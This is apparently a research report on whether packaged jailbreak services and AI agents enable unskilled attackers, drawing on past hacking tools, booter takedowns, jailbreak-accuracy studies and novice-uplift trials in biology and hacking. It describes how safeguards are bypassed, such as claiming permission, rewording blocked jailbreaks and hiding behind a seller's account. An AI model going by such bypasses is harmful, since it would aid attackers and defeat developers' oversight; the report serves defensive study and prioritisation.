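Developers and security researchers sometimes see what attackers type, and this evidence is more worrying than what people choose to tell each other in forum posts.

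In the attackers' sessions that Cisco Talos examined, nobody used a sophisticated jailbreak. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that safeguards were helping to prevent new kinds of harm from growing. The two groups studied different people, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Cisco Talos studied attackers who were already using AI, so its sample was less likely to include people who had given up after a refusal. Hughes and colleagues studied forum posts, which can include complaints from people who tried and failed.

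If users can often get a model to help with hacking just by claiming they have permission, their chance of success without a tool (p0) is already high, and a packaged jailbreak can add little.

The developers' reports describe serious operations by people who mostly used the models directly. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and extort money, and may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month. The 2026 reports from Anthropic and Google, discussed earlier, give more detail on how attacks run and how sellers keep access than on what buyers could do before buying.

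AI can greatly increase what one person produces. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a professionally engineered malware framework that analysts first took for the work of a coordinated team. A single developer had built it with a commercial AI programming tool, but that developer may well have been capable already.

Misuse reports can't show how many newcomers there are, because developers choose which cases to publish and prefer striking ones. Each developer also sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic, for example, may notice Trim's requests to Claude but can't see Trim's customers.

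### The missing customer survey

Almost no source measures buyers' skill. Investigators inspected code, bought samples, read advertisements and traced payments, but none tested customers or asked what they had managed before. Knowing buyers' skill could change the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 1,000 customers and 95% of them get past the safeguards with it. Without it, 90% of practised jailbreakers and 20% of novices would succeed. The service would then enable 50 more customers to succeed if all were practised, and 750 more if all were novices.

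| Customers who are novices | Practised customers the service adds | Novices it adds | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| 50% | 25 | 375 | 400 |
| 90% | 5 | 675 | 680 |

The same number of sales could therefore mean 120 additional people or 680. Revenue, subscriber counts and prices don't show which is the case. Neither does a simple interface, because experts like convenience too.

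Better evidence may already exist in service logs and forum archives. Microsoft alleges that the relay software in the Storm-2139 case recorded users' prompts and the filters' decisions. Logs like these could show whether a customer arrived with working jailbreaks or typed plain requests and relied on the service to get past the filters. Researchers could also check whether people who publicly reviewed a service had posted their own jailbreaks or code before buying it, though this would miss customers who never post.

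## What happened when earlier attack tools became easy to use?

There is no survey of the people who buy jailbreak services, so older hacking tools are the best guide to what happens when an attack becomes easy. People have been packaging hacking skills into tools for others since at least the 1990s, and many of the tools raised fears that large numbers of amateurs would start attacking. For each tool, we need to know whether more people attacked and how anyone could tell, because a tool can be very popular with people who were already attacking. In this section, a novice is someone without hacking skill.

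### AOHell and SATAN

The term "script kiddie", for an unskilled attacker who runs tools written by others, dates back to the late 1980s. A 2000 Carnegie Mellon University report for the US Department of Defense described script kiddies as immature but often just as dangerous as other intruders, and said they often chose targets at random.

Many of them started on America Online (AOL), then a popular way of getting online. In 1994 a 17-year-old who went by Da Chronic released AOHell, a Windows program for abusing the service. It let users flood inboxes, knock people offline, or pose as AOL staff to ask for passwords. It also generated valid-looking credit card numbers, which users could use to open accounts that worked for about a month, until AOL tried to send the first bill. AOL tended to ban people who used such programs, so a supply of new accounts mattered as much as the attacks. Jailbreak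 services that bundle an account with a jailbreak solve the same problem.

Da Chronic wanted more than 20,000 "idiots" to use AOHell to annoy everyone else. There seems to be no reliable count of how many did. Thousands of similar programs followed, so there was clearly demand for them, and few of the teenagers who used them could have written one. AOHell very probably increased the number of people who harassed others on AOL, but this is a guess based on what the program did and who was available to use it.

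SATAN, released in April 1995, caused much more alarm. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote it so system administrators could check their own networks for known weaknesses. The user typed a target into a form in a web browser and got a table of results, with a tutorial on each weakness. An intruder could use it the same way. The US Department of Justice made threats over it, and one newspaper compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to random addresses.

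The predicted wave of break-ins is hard to find in the records. The CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of security incidents, counted 2,340 in 1994, 2,412 in 1995 and 2,573 in 1996. Reports rose 3% in 1995, the year SATAN was released, after rising 75% in 1994, and the internet was growing very quickly throughout. These figures include only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to report, so a modest increase could easily have gone unrecorded. Administrators may also have used SATAN to fix weaknesses before intruders found them, which would hide any harm it did. But a very large increase in attackers should have been visible even in such crude figures.

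SATAN only found weaknesses, and an intruder still had to know how to exploit them. Later tools did that part too.

### Exploit kits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. In 2006, criminals began selling exploit kits, which attack the computers of people who visit a rigged website. One of the first, WebAttacker, cost about $15 and came with technical support. It helped the buyer set up the website, send emails to lure people there, and infect their computers through browser flaws that the buyer didn't need to understand.

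Blackhole, a kit that criminals could buy or rent, appeared in 2010. The security company Malwarebytes considered it the main way of delivering malware in 2012 and much of 2013. Its use fell sharply when police arrested the people behind it in late 2013. Many attackers evidently depended on a supplier for something they couldn't or didn't want to do themselves.

The people who used exploit kits were not necessarily new to crime. The gang behind Angler, another leading kit, built it to steal from bank accounts and only later rented it to other criminals. Blackhole's share of infections would look the same whether novices had started using it or experienced criminals had switched to it for convenience. Use of the kits declined from 2017, probably because of arrests, more secure software and criminals' move to other methods, such as malicious Office documents.

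### Metasploit and published attack code

Metasploit is a free, legal tool that HD Moore first released in late 2003. It lets a security tester choose an exploit, combine it with the code that will run on the target after the break-in, and launch the attack. In 2011 the security specialist Josh Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of casual attackers grows as fast as Metasploit does. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) adds that a new exploit sometimes becomes a Metasploit module within hours, and anyone with the program can then use it.

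Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for these casual attackers in four years of recordings from about 50 sets of honeypots in 30 countries. Honeypots are decoy machines that log what attackers do. The researchers ran Metasploit's attacks against the same kind of decoy in a laboratory, then searched the recordings for similar traffic. About 19,000 of roughly 150,000 groups of recorded attacks matched. Other tools can leave the same traces, so the researchers kept only groups whose activity peaked within five days of the release of the matching Metasploit module, which left about 700.

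Attacks in these groups peaked the day after a module came out and mostly stopped within another day. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected script kiddies to produce a slow rise and fall as word spread. They concluded that the attackers were a limited number of determined, well-organised people who tried each new exploit immediately and probably controlled networks of hijacked computers.

But the method favours this conclusion. If amateurs had started using a module three weeks late and pushed the peak outside the window, the researchers would have discarded that group. A looser filter found 80 more groups with a similar burst, but it still excluded any group that had been active before the release. The honeypots also mostly recorded people scanning large parts of the internet, which was hard to do from Metasploit's graphical interface. A novice who clicked through an attack on one chosen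 target would probably never have reached a honeypot. The study is good evidence that organised attackers used the public tool, but it doesn't show how many novices did.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* covers almost 60,000 software flaws published from 2017 to 2020, repair records from nearly 500 organisations, and attacks detected by security devices around the world. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore used about 20% of the flaws with exploit code (1.3 ÷ 6.5), but only about 2.6% of those without (2.4 ÷ 93.5). Among exploited flaws, those with published exploit code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

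Some of this gap must come from the choice of flaws, since a serious flaw in popular software attracts both criminals and researchers who publish code. When the analysts looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code on a remote machine, the gap grew to nearly 30 times, so the type of flaw doesn't seem to explain it, though the popularity of the software still might. Published code probably leads to more attacks, but Kenna counted attacks and targets, not attackers, and one person with a script can attack thousands of organisations.

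The effect of packaging is even harder to isolate. The Cyentia Institute, which carried out Kenna's analysis, found in other work that every flaw with a Metasploit module also had exploit code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If attackers used flaws with modules more often than flaws with exploit code but no module, the module may not be the reason, because people presumably write modules for the most useful flaws, which attackers would prefer anyway.

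People who publish attack code often argue that it helps defenders by proving that a flaw is real and pushing organisations to fix it. Kenna tested one version of this argument and found that organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came out before the patch, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Attacks also came an average of 98 days earlier when the code came first. So publishing before a patch exists seems to harm defenders. Publishing afterwards may still help them, since Kenna did not compare it with never publishing. Kenna also sells software that tells customers which flaws to fix first, and that software is more valuable if exploit code is a good warning sign.

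According to Dark Reading's *What The IPS Saw*, Moore found earlier attack data from HP interesting but not compelling evidence that exploitation increases after a patch.

### Booters

Booters provide the best available evidence on both questions, because researchers have measured their use for years. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or website with so much traffic that it goes offline. The customer pays, enters a target and clicks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical price of $10 to $20 a month. Most attacks last only minutes and couldn't take down a well-protected site, but they can disconnect a home from the internet. Gamers use them against opponents, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams.

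Booter customers need almost no technical skill, but in their conference slides, Collier and colleagues describe the people who manage a booter's servers as having mid-level technical skills and doing tedious, low-status work. Some customers do acquire these skills, since many booter operators began as customers.

A leaked database from the booter vDOS listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks. Webstresser, the largest booter when police closed it in April 2018, had over 136,000 registered users, according to Kelly's *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*. Sophos (2018) reported Europol's estimate that Webstresser was behind more than four million attacks. That is an average of about 29 attacks per registered user, though some users surely never attacked anyone and others attacked constantly.

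Most of these people probably could not have launched such an attack alone. One sign is that few visitors to booter sites hid their internet addresses. When police seized dozens of booters in December 2022 and May 2023, they redirected visitors to a page run by researchers, who recorded the traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that only 2.3% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that conceals the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. The researchers take this as a sign that the users were unskilled. But many customers believed booters were legal, which could also explain why they didn't hide. The visits came from 653,107 internet addresses in under eight months. This number only roughly indicates the size of the audience, because one person can have several addresses and some visitors were just curious.

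#### What police action did

If a tool enables people to attack, taking it away should reduce attacks. Collier and colleagues tested this with two sets of data. One came from honeypots that imitate the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. The other came from the attack counters that booters display on their websites to impress customers. Operators could fake these counts, but they looked like real data and fell at the same times as the honeypot counts.

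The researchers fitted a model to the weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, it is

ln(expected attacks) = a + b × week + seasonal effects + c × intervention

Here "intervention" is 1 in the weeks after a police action or similar event and 0 otherwise, and the event multiplies the number of attacks by eᶜ. For the FBI's operation in December 2018, c was −0.393, a fall of 32%. The value of b was about 0.01, so apart from these events and the seasons, attacks grew by about 1% a week, or roughly two thirds a year.

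| Event | Estimated change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over vDOS (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack software (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

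Closing a forum section made booters harder to find and compare, and attacks fell for three months even though the closure took no attack software away from anyone. Finding a working service seems to have been an obstacle for unskilled customers.

The estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers first looked for unusual drops and then matched them to events. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in most of the countries studied, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

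A British advertising campaign provides the best evidence about new users. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling young people who searched for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) that such attacks are illegal. In 2017, attacks had been rising in both Britain and the United States, with trend slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 on a scaled index. During the campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1, or roughly flat.

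Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept new people out, and that growth in Britain had therefore come from newcomers, not from existing customers attacking more often. This makes sense because regular customers don't need to search for a booter. But the inference rests on one comparison between two countries, and the data show where the victims were, not the attackers. Similar adverts later had mixed results in other European countries.

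#### The later takedowns

In December 2022, police seized the websites of 48 booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 they seized 11, most of which they had seized before. Using four independent sources of attack data, Vu and colleagues found that attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave, for at most about six weeks. Part of that fall may have been the usual Christmas lull. The second wave had no clear effect.

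Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned. But the first-wave sites that returned got 80–90% fewer visits than before, even though most had kept nearly the same name. Attacks recovered anyway, so customers must have found other booters or other methods. The police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, these were meant to make people wonder whether the next booter they joined belonged to the police.

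Booters greatly increased the number of people who launched attacks, but ease of use alone may not have been enough. In most of the countries that Collier and colleagues compared, attacks stayed flat until early 2017, although booters had been cheap and simple for years. Most of the later growth came from a newer technique that amplified traffic more strongly. A product like this probably has to work well and be easy to use before it spreads.

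### What criminals couldn't buy ready-made

A booter carries out the whole attack, whereas most cybercrime has several stages. An extortionist who locks up a company's files needs malicious software, a way to deliver it, someone to deal with the victims, and a way to collect the money. If all of these were for sale, a novice could set up a criminal business without any technical skill. Lemos (2014), in *Cyber Black Markets Give Broad Access to Sophisticated Malware Tools*, reported that online markets already gave even the least technical criminals access to complex software.

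van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, checked what people were actually buying. They analysed eight anonymous marketplaces from 2011 to 2017, including Silk Road and AlphaBay. First they worked out which 13 components the main criminal business models need. Then they trained a program to sort about 44,000 listings, and used customer feedback to estimate sales.

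Three components, including customer support for victims, did not seem to be on sale. The other ten brought in about $8.5 million over the whole period, but 93% of that came from "cash-out" products, mostly stolen credit card details. Malware earned about $58,000 and exploits about $18,000. The researchers note that ransomware alone made more than $1 billion in 2016, by the FBI's estimate. If newcomers could enter such a profitable business just by buying the parts, sales of those parts should have soared. They didn't, so something that these markets didn't sell was still keeping people out.

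The figures are incomplete because not every buyer leaves feedback, and subscription services, which include many booters, don't suit this kind of marketplace. Revenue could also be low despite many users, since the typical malware listing cost about $5. But buyers left only 2,446 pieces of feedback on malware in six years, which doesn't suggest heavy demand.

Van Wegberg and colleagues also noticed that the most fully ready-made products, such as booters, seemed to attract mainly ordinary people attacking other ordinary people.

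### Apps that make fake nudes

The closest parallel to booters among AI products is the "nudify" app, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Making such pictures used to require skill at photo editing or the ability to set up image-generating software, but app users only have to upload a photo.

The research company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 of these services in September 2023 alone. Some visitors may not have used the services, and some users must have been able to edit photos already. But in 2020 the company Sensity found that people using a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. It is hard to believe that skilled photo editors would have made anywhere near that many by hand, so these apps almost certainly increased the number of people who create such images.

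Nudify apps are strong evidence about what happens when a tool replaces a skill, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks. Many of them run on image models that never had safeguards or were trained for this purpose, so users have no safeguards to defeat. The Storm-2139 program is closer to a jailbreak tool because it helped people get forbidden images out of a protected service, but the number of people who used it is unknown.

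Success with these tools is also unusually easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a fake nude looks convincing or whether a booter's target has gone offline. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get a chemical procedure can't check the result so easily. Booters and nudify apps are therefore a good guide to what jailbreak tools could do for harassment, fake pictures and simple fraud, but a poor guide for harms that require subject knowledge.

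### Where the comparison with jailbreak tools fails

In ordinary computer security, thousands of separate organisations have to install each patch, and many are slow. Kenna found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. A published exploit can keep working for years on unpatched machines.

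A hosted model has one owner, who can change its safeguards and stop a packaged jailbreak everywhere on the same day. Jailbreak tools therefore probably stay useful against hosted models for less time than Metasploit's history suggests. But the owner's advantage is limited, because rewording can revive a blocked jailbreak, as it did with GPT-3.5 in 2023, whereas a software patch usually closes a specific flaw.

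Developers of hosted models can also identify users more easily than police could identify booter users. Police had to seize databases or set up fake sites, while developers already have each user's account and requests. Developers mostly lose this advantage when people use a jailbreak service, which hides them behind the seller's account.

Downloaded models are harder to shut down than booters. A booter needs servers, a website and a way to take payments, and police took half the market offline in a day. An uncensored model on somebody's own computer needs none of these. For example, the creator of DeepNude, a nudify program from 2019, withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but people had already downloaded it and kept sharing copies.

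Metasploit's exploits work on fewer machines as owners install patches, but a downloaded model doesn't depend on a flaw in someone else's system.

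## Does getting past the safeguards make a novice dangerous?

A packaged tool removes the need for jailbreak skill, but its user may still lack the subject knowledge to judge the model's answers and act on them. The model may not make up for that gap. In this section, "novice" means someone without subject knowledge, whatever their jailbreak skill.

The formula used so far counts the people a tool gets past the safeguards. Two more probabilities extend it to people who complete the harmful task:

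added completions = W × a × (p1 − p0) × (h1 − h0)

Here h1 is a person's chance of completing the task with the model's help, and h0 is their chance without it, using anything else available, such as search engines and textbooks. The uplift is h1 minus h0. In the invented middling case from earlier, a tool got 550 more people past the safeguards. The tool adds 11 people who complete the task if the uplift is two percentage points for each person, and 110 if it is 20 points.

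### Does a jailbroken model still give good answers?

The model's help is worth less if the jailbreak makes its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with harmless questions, because it is hard to grade instructions for a weapon. They made models refuse questions about maths or biology, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with that of the original models. The tax is the share of accuracy lost, counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered:

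jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The worst of the eight jailbreaks tested reduced a model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 normally got 93.9% of grade-school problems right, so losing 91% of that accuracy would leave it with about 8%. But other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Larger versions of Llama lost about as much as smaller ones.

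A year later, Anthropic researchers reached a less comforting conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology. For each jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, assuming a serious attacker would do the same.

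Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across all the jailbreaks. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. Even when jailbroken, it beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every question set.

The two papers conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because 92% is a worst case and 33.1% is an average. The papers also tested different jailbreaks, and keeping the best of ten scores lowers the measured loss. But Zhu and colleagues' finding that stronger models lose less is hard to dismiss, because it held for almost every jailbreak they tried. In the transcripts they examined, stronger models could follow convoluted prompts that weaker ones misread.

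A jailbreak that preserves most of a model's accuracy helps an attacker only if it also gets past the filters, and Anthropic's current filters block most of the 28 jailbreaks. The main exception was the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique. Multiplying the share of requests that got through by the share of accuracy that remained gives a rough estimate of how much of the model's ability an attacker would have left.

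| Jailbreak | Requests that got past the filter | Accuracy lost | Performance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute's automated technique | 92–100% | Under 5% | At least 87% |
| Its closest competitor | 84% on two of three models | 10–14% | 72–76% |
| Complicated jailbreaks that often got through | 52–92% | About a third | 35–61% |

The last column is only approximate because Zhu and colleagues measured filter evasion on 25 harmful biology requests and accuracy on harmless questions.

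The capability lost to jailbreaking may still matter for long tasks. Averaged over all five models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the questions that needed the least reasoning and by 21.8% on those that needed the most. In a small preliminary test where Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task, the average loss was 40%. Small losses can also compound over many steps. If a jailbreak cuts the chance of getting each step right by 7.7%, it cuts the chance of getting ten steps right in a row by 55% (1 − 0.923¹⁰), unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to count on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

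### Biology at a computer and in a laboratory

Two experiments published in February 2026 gave novices AI models from mid-2025 and got very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on hard biology problems that they solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without AI.

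AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and the ratio of the percentages is closer to 3.4. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had at most half an hour per question.

The novices were bad at judging the answers. When those using AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some participants must have ignored good answers or made them worse.

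The models' safeguards were on, and Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that 89.6% of AI users reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. In the main text, they say only that the same 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because someone can struggle with a refusal and not mention it. Some participants also had experience writing prompts, and many of the questions may not have triggered the safeguards.

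In the second experiment, novices did hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, half studied a biological science, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

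The developers' safety filters were off, so the AI group had close to what a perfect jailbreak tool would provide, with no loss of accuracy from jailbreaking. The models may still have refused some requests because of their training.

| Laboratory task | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Growing cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% |

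The difference on the core tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.759). The difference in growing cells just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI users also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

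Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters predicted 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks.

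The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also had an easier task than a real attacker, who would have to find the materials and set up a laboratory.

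Newer evidence from biology is limited. In a trial for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection had novices use either its new model, Beam, or the existing model Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong for a trial with few participants, an extreme outlier and no laboratory work.

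People with some training may benefit more than complete novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience made AI more useful, but they could test this only for growing cells. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that the biological misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involved scientific researchers. A packaged jailbreak might therefore be most dangerous when used by a trained biologist who couldn't jailbreak a model without it.

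### Ransomware from someone who couldn't write it

Testing software is much easier for a novice than testing a biological virus. If a program fails, the user can paste the error message into the model and ask for a correction.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in the UK who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller advertised it on criminal forums from January 2025 for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. Anthropic thinks the seller couldn't have written the encryption or the features that evade security software without Claude. If so, the model replaced knowledge that used to take years to learn, and the seller could then sell the ransomware to buyers who knew even less.

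Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from their use of Claude, so it may have underestimated someone who used Claude for convenience. The company also doesn't report how many buyers or victims there were. Someone with apparently little skill was able to make a product worth advertising, but we can't tell from this case how many others could do the same.

Experiments with people new to hacking have found smaller effects. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run at the research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and half of the participants had chatbots from 2025 to help them. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical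 skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

The safeguards slowed people down in this trial. Half of the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those users needed at least three follow-ups. A jailbreak tool could have saved them this trouble, but it probably wouldn't have enabled them to complete the harder attacks, where most people failed for other reasons.

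The benefit is clearer on smaller tasks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks. Those with code from mid-2025 models got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among people who worked both with and without the code, weaker performers gained the most. Models rarely refused when the researchers asked for one small step at a time, so novices who did the same would have had little need for a jailbreak tool.

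### When an agent does the whole task

These trials mostly tested people who asked a chatbot for help and then did the work themselves. An AI agent can run commands, read the results and try again, so the user needs to understand much less.

For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused RAND's own hacking challenges, this time giving them to the programming agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

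The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what non-experts could not do in 2025. That is convincing for these challenges. Nobody repeated the trial with novices, but the researchers contributed so little that a novice could probably have done the same. The test is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the target systems had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond. A novice would also have to choose a target, avoid being traced and make money from the break-in.

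The models in the earlier trials are also well out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have improved faster than expected. At the February rate, that length would grow more than tenfold in the roughly 16 months between the release of GPT-5, one of the models in RAND's trial, and December 2026.

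Real attacks partly support the idea that hacking skill matters less. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". It cites individuals who attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. But its cases also include a suspected Russian espionage operation and apparent affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established extortion group. These attackers are hardly novices, and AI may mostly have let them do more.

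Evidence from hacking contests is mixed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents. The AI teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges overall but only 1.69 times as many among the top 5%, which suggests that agents help weaker players most. In a later contest, described in Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, while most weaker teams did not and fell behind. Agents may be able to replace skill, but skilled people seem quicker to adopt them. Teams chose whether to use AI in these contests, so neither result isolates its effect.

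Agents can also do some of the computer work in biology. In a case study from the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, someone without expertise in biology used Claude Code to retrain a specialised biological model and effectively remove one of its safety measures. This is worrying, but someone would still have to turn the model's output into a physical organism.

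Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that AI can help with the physical work as well. Papers and manuals have always been available, but a lone attacker can't learn from them why an experiment failed, whereas a model can act as a mentor. Klempner also cites a pattern in which about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles. If that is right, halving the effort would double the number who keep going, even if the model provided only information they could have found elsewhere.

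The laboratory trial supports part of this argument. AI users grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, but they were no more likely to finish the core tasks. Klempner relies on tests by Alice, which employs him and sells AI safety services. Alice's specialists judged that several leading models gave usable help with weapons in ordinary conversation, without technical jailbreaks, but nobody tried to follow the instructions.

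A lack of practical skill therefore probably still stops most novices in laboratory biology, although the best evidence for this comes from models more than a year old. In hacking, agents have already made it much easier for novices to attack poorly defended systems. A jailbreak that unlocks an agent could be far more useful to a novice than one that unlocks a chatbot, unless the loss of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues saw in their agent test is typical.

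### Fraud and harassment

Many harms take little subject knowledge to cause. Almost anyone can judge whether a fake nude, a threatening message or a romance scam is convincing, and a scammer soon finds out whether victims are paying. For such tasks, a person who has got past the safeguards can usually use the output straight away.

Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. They describe these harms as well documented, but say data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

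Some frauds do take technical skill, and AI can supply it. In its 2025 report, Anthropic describes North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for their government. They used Claude to prepare for interviews, write code and understand colleagues' small talk. Anthropic says they seemed unable to do basic programming or communicate professionally without it, yet they kept their jobs. North Korea had previously relied for this scheme on people with years of specialist training.

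These workers may not have needed a jailbreak, since most of their requests would look normal coming from an honest programmer. The same is true of much ordinary fraud, where a polite email or a convincing profile is harmful only because of what the sender does with it. For these tasks h1 can be high, but p0 is high too, so there are few people left for a jailbreak tool to add.

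## Which defences should come first?

Developers can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency. A jailbreak that produces a fake news story matters much less than one that gives a low-skilled hacker a working attack on a hospital, and a technique that only one specialist knows matters less than the same technique in an app. Developers whose hosted models are still vulnerable to common jailbreaks should first add the layered filters that their competitors already use. After that, the most useful steps are to learn of new jailbreaks early, block them quickly, and limit the most dangerous abilities to users whose identity the developer has checked. In this section, a copier is someone who relies on a jailbreak that another person found, whether as a prompt or inside a packaged tool, and an expert is someone who can find new ones.

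### Scoring a jailbreak

Software security has had a common way of scoring flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades. AI developers had no agreed equivalent in summer 2026, when Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only hacking and has four axes. Two of them, ease of weaponization and discoverability, measure the work a tool saves, as discussed earlier.

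| Axis | What raises the score | What a packaged tool changes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker further beyond existing tools | Nothing |
| Breadth | The technique works on more kinds of target or attack | Usually nothing, though a tool can combine several techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | A lot |
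| Discoverability | Attackers can get hold of the technique more easily | A lot, if the tool is easy to find |

The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Addition makes sense if the axes work in the same way, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

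log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

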